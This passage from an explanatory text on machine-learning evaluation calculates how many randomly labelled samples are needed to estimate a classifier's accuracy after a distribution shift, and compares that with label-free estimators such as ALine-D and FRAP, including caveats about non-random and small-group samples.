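σ = √(p(1 − p)/n).

For a sample that is not too small, this share is approximately normally distributed. A normal variable lies on average √(2/π)σ, or about 0.80σ, from its mean, so

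MAE ≈ √(2/π) × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Setting p = 0.7 and MAE = 0.065 and solving for n gives

n ≈ (2/π) × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.065² = 0.1337 / 0.004225 = 31.6.

About 32 labels are therefore enough for an average error of 6.5 points. The exact binomial calculation gives the same error, so the normal approximation is adequate here. The next table gives the number of labels needed in other cases.

| True accuracy | Labels for an MAE of 6.5 points | For 2 points | For 1 point |
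|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38 | 398 | 1,592 |
| 70% | 32 | 335 | 1,337 |
| 90% | 14 | 144 | 573 |

Labelling has less of an advantage over a label-free method that works well. On the shifts where agreement followed a line, ALine-D's errors were mostly between 1 and 2 percentage points. For a classifier with 70% accuracy, it would take hundreds of labels to match that. Labels can also be expensive, for example when several specialists have to examine each scan.

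If a random sample of the shifted data is labelled, the margin of error of the accuracy estimate can be calculated, whatever the shift. With 32 labels and an accuracy of 70%, the 95% margin of error is about 16 points, and with 400 labels it is 4.5. FRAP's errors ranged from about 2 points on one group of test sets to 12 on another, and a user with a new dataset cannot tell which to expect.

Labels also resolve the ambiguity that no label-free method can. After the 120-degree turn, the classifier gets every labelled point wrong. If it were 95% accurate, the chance of it getting three randomly chosen points all wrong would be 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000.

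This calculation holds only if the sample is random. If confidence is informative, labelling only the least confident inputs underestimates the classifier's accuracy. It also misses the confident errors that shortcuts cause. A random sample can still contain too few members of a small group. If the group makes up 5% of the population, a sample of 32 inputs should include only one or two of its members on average, so estimating accuracy on the group requires a separate sample from it.
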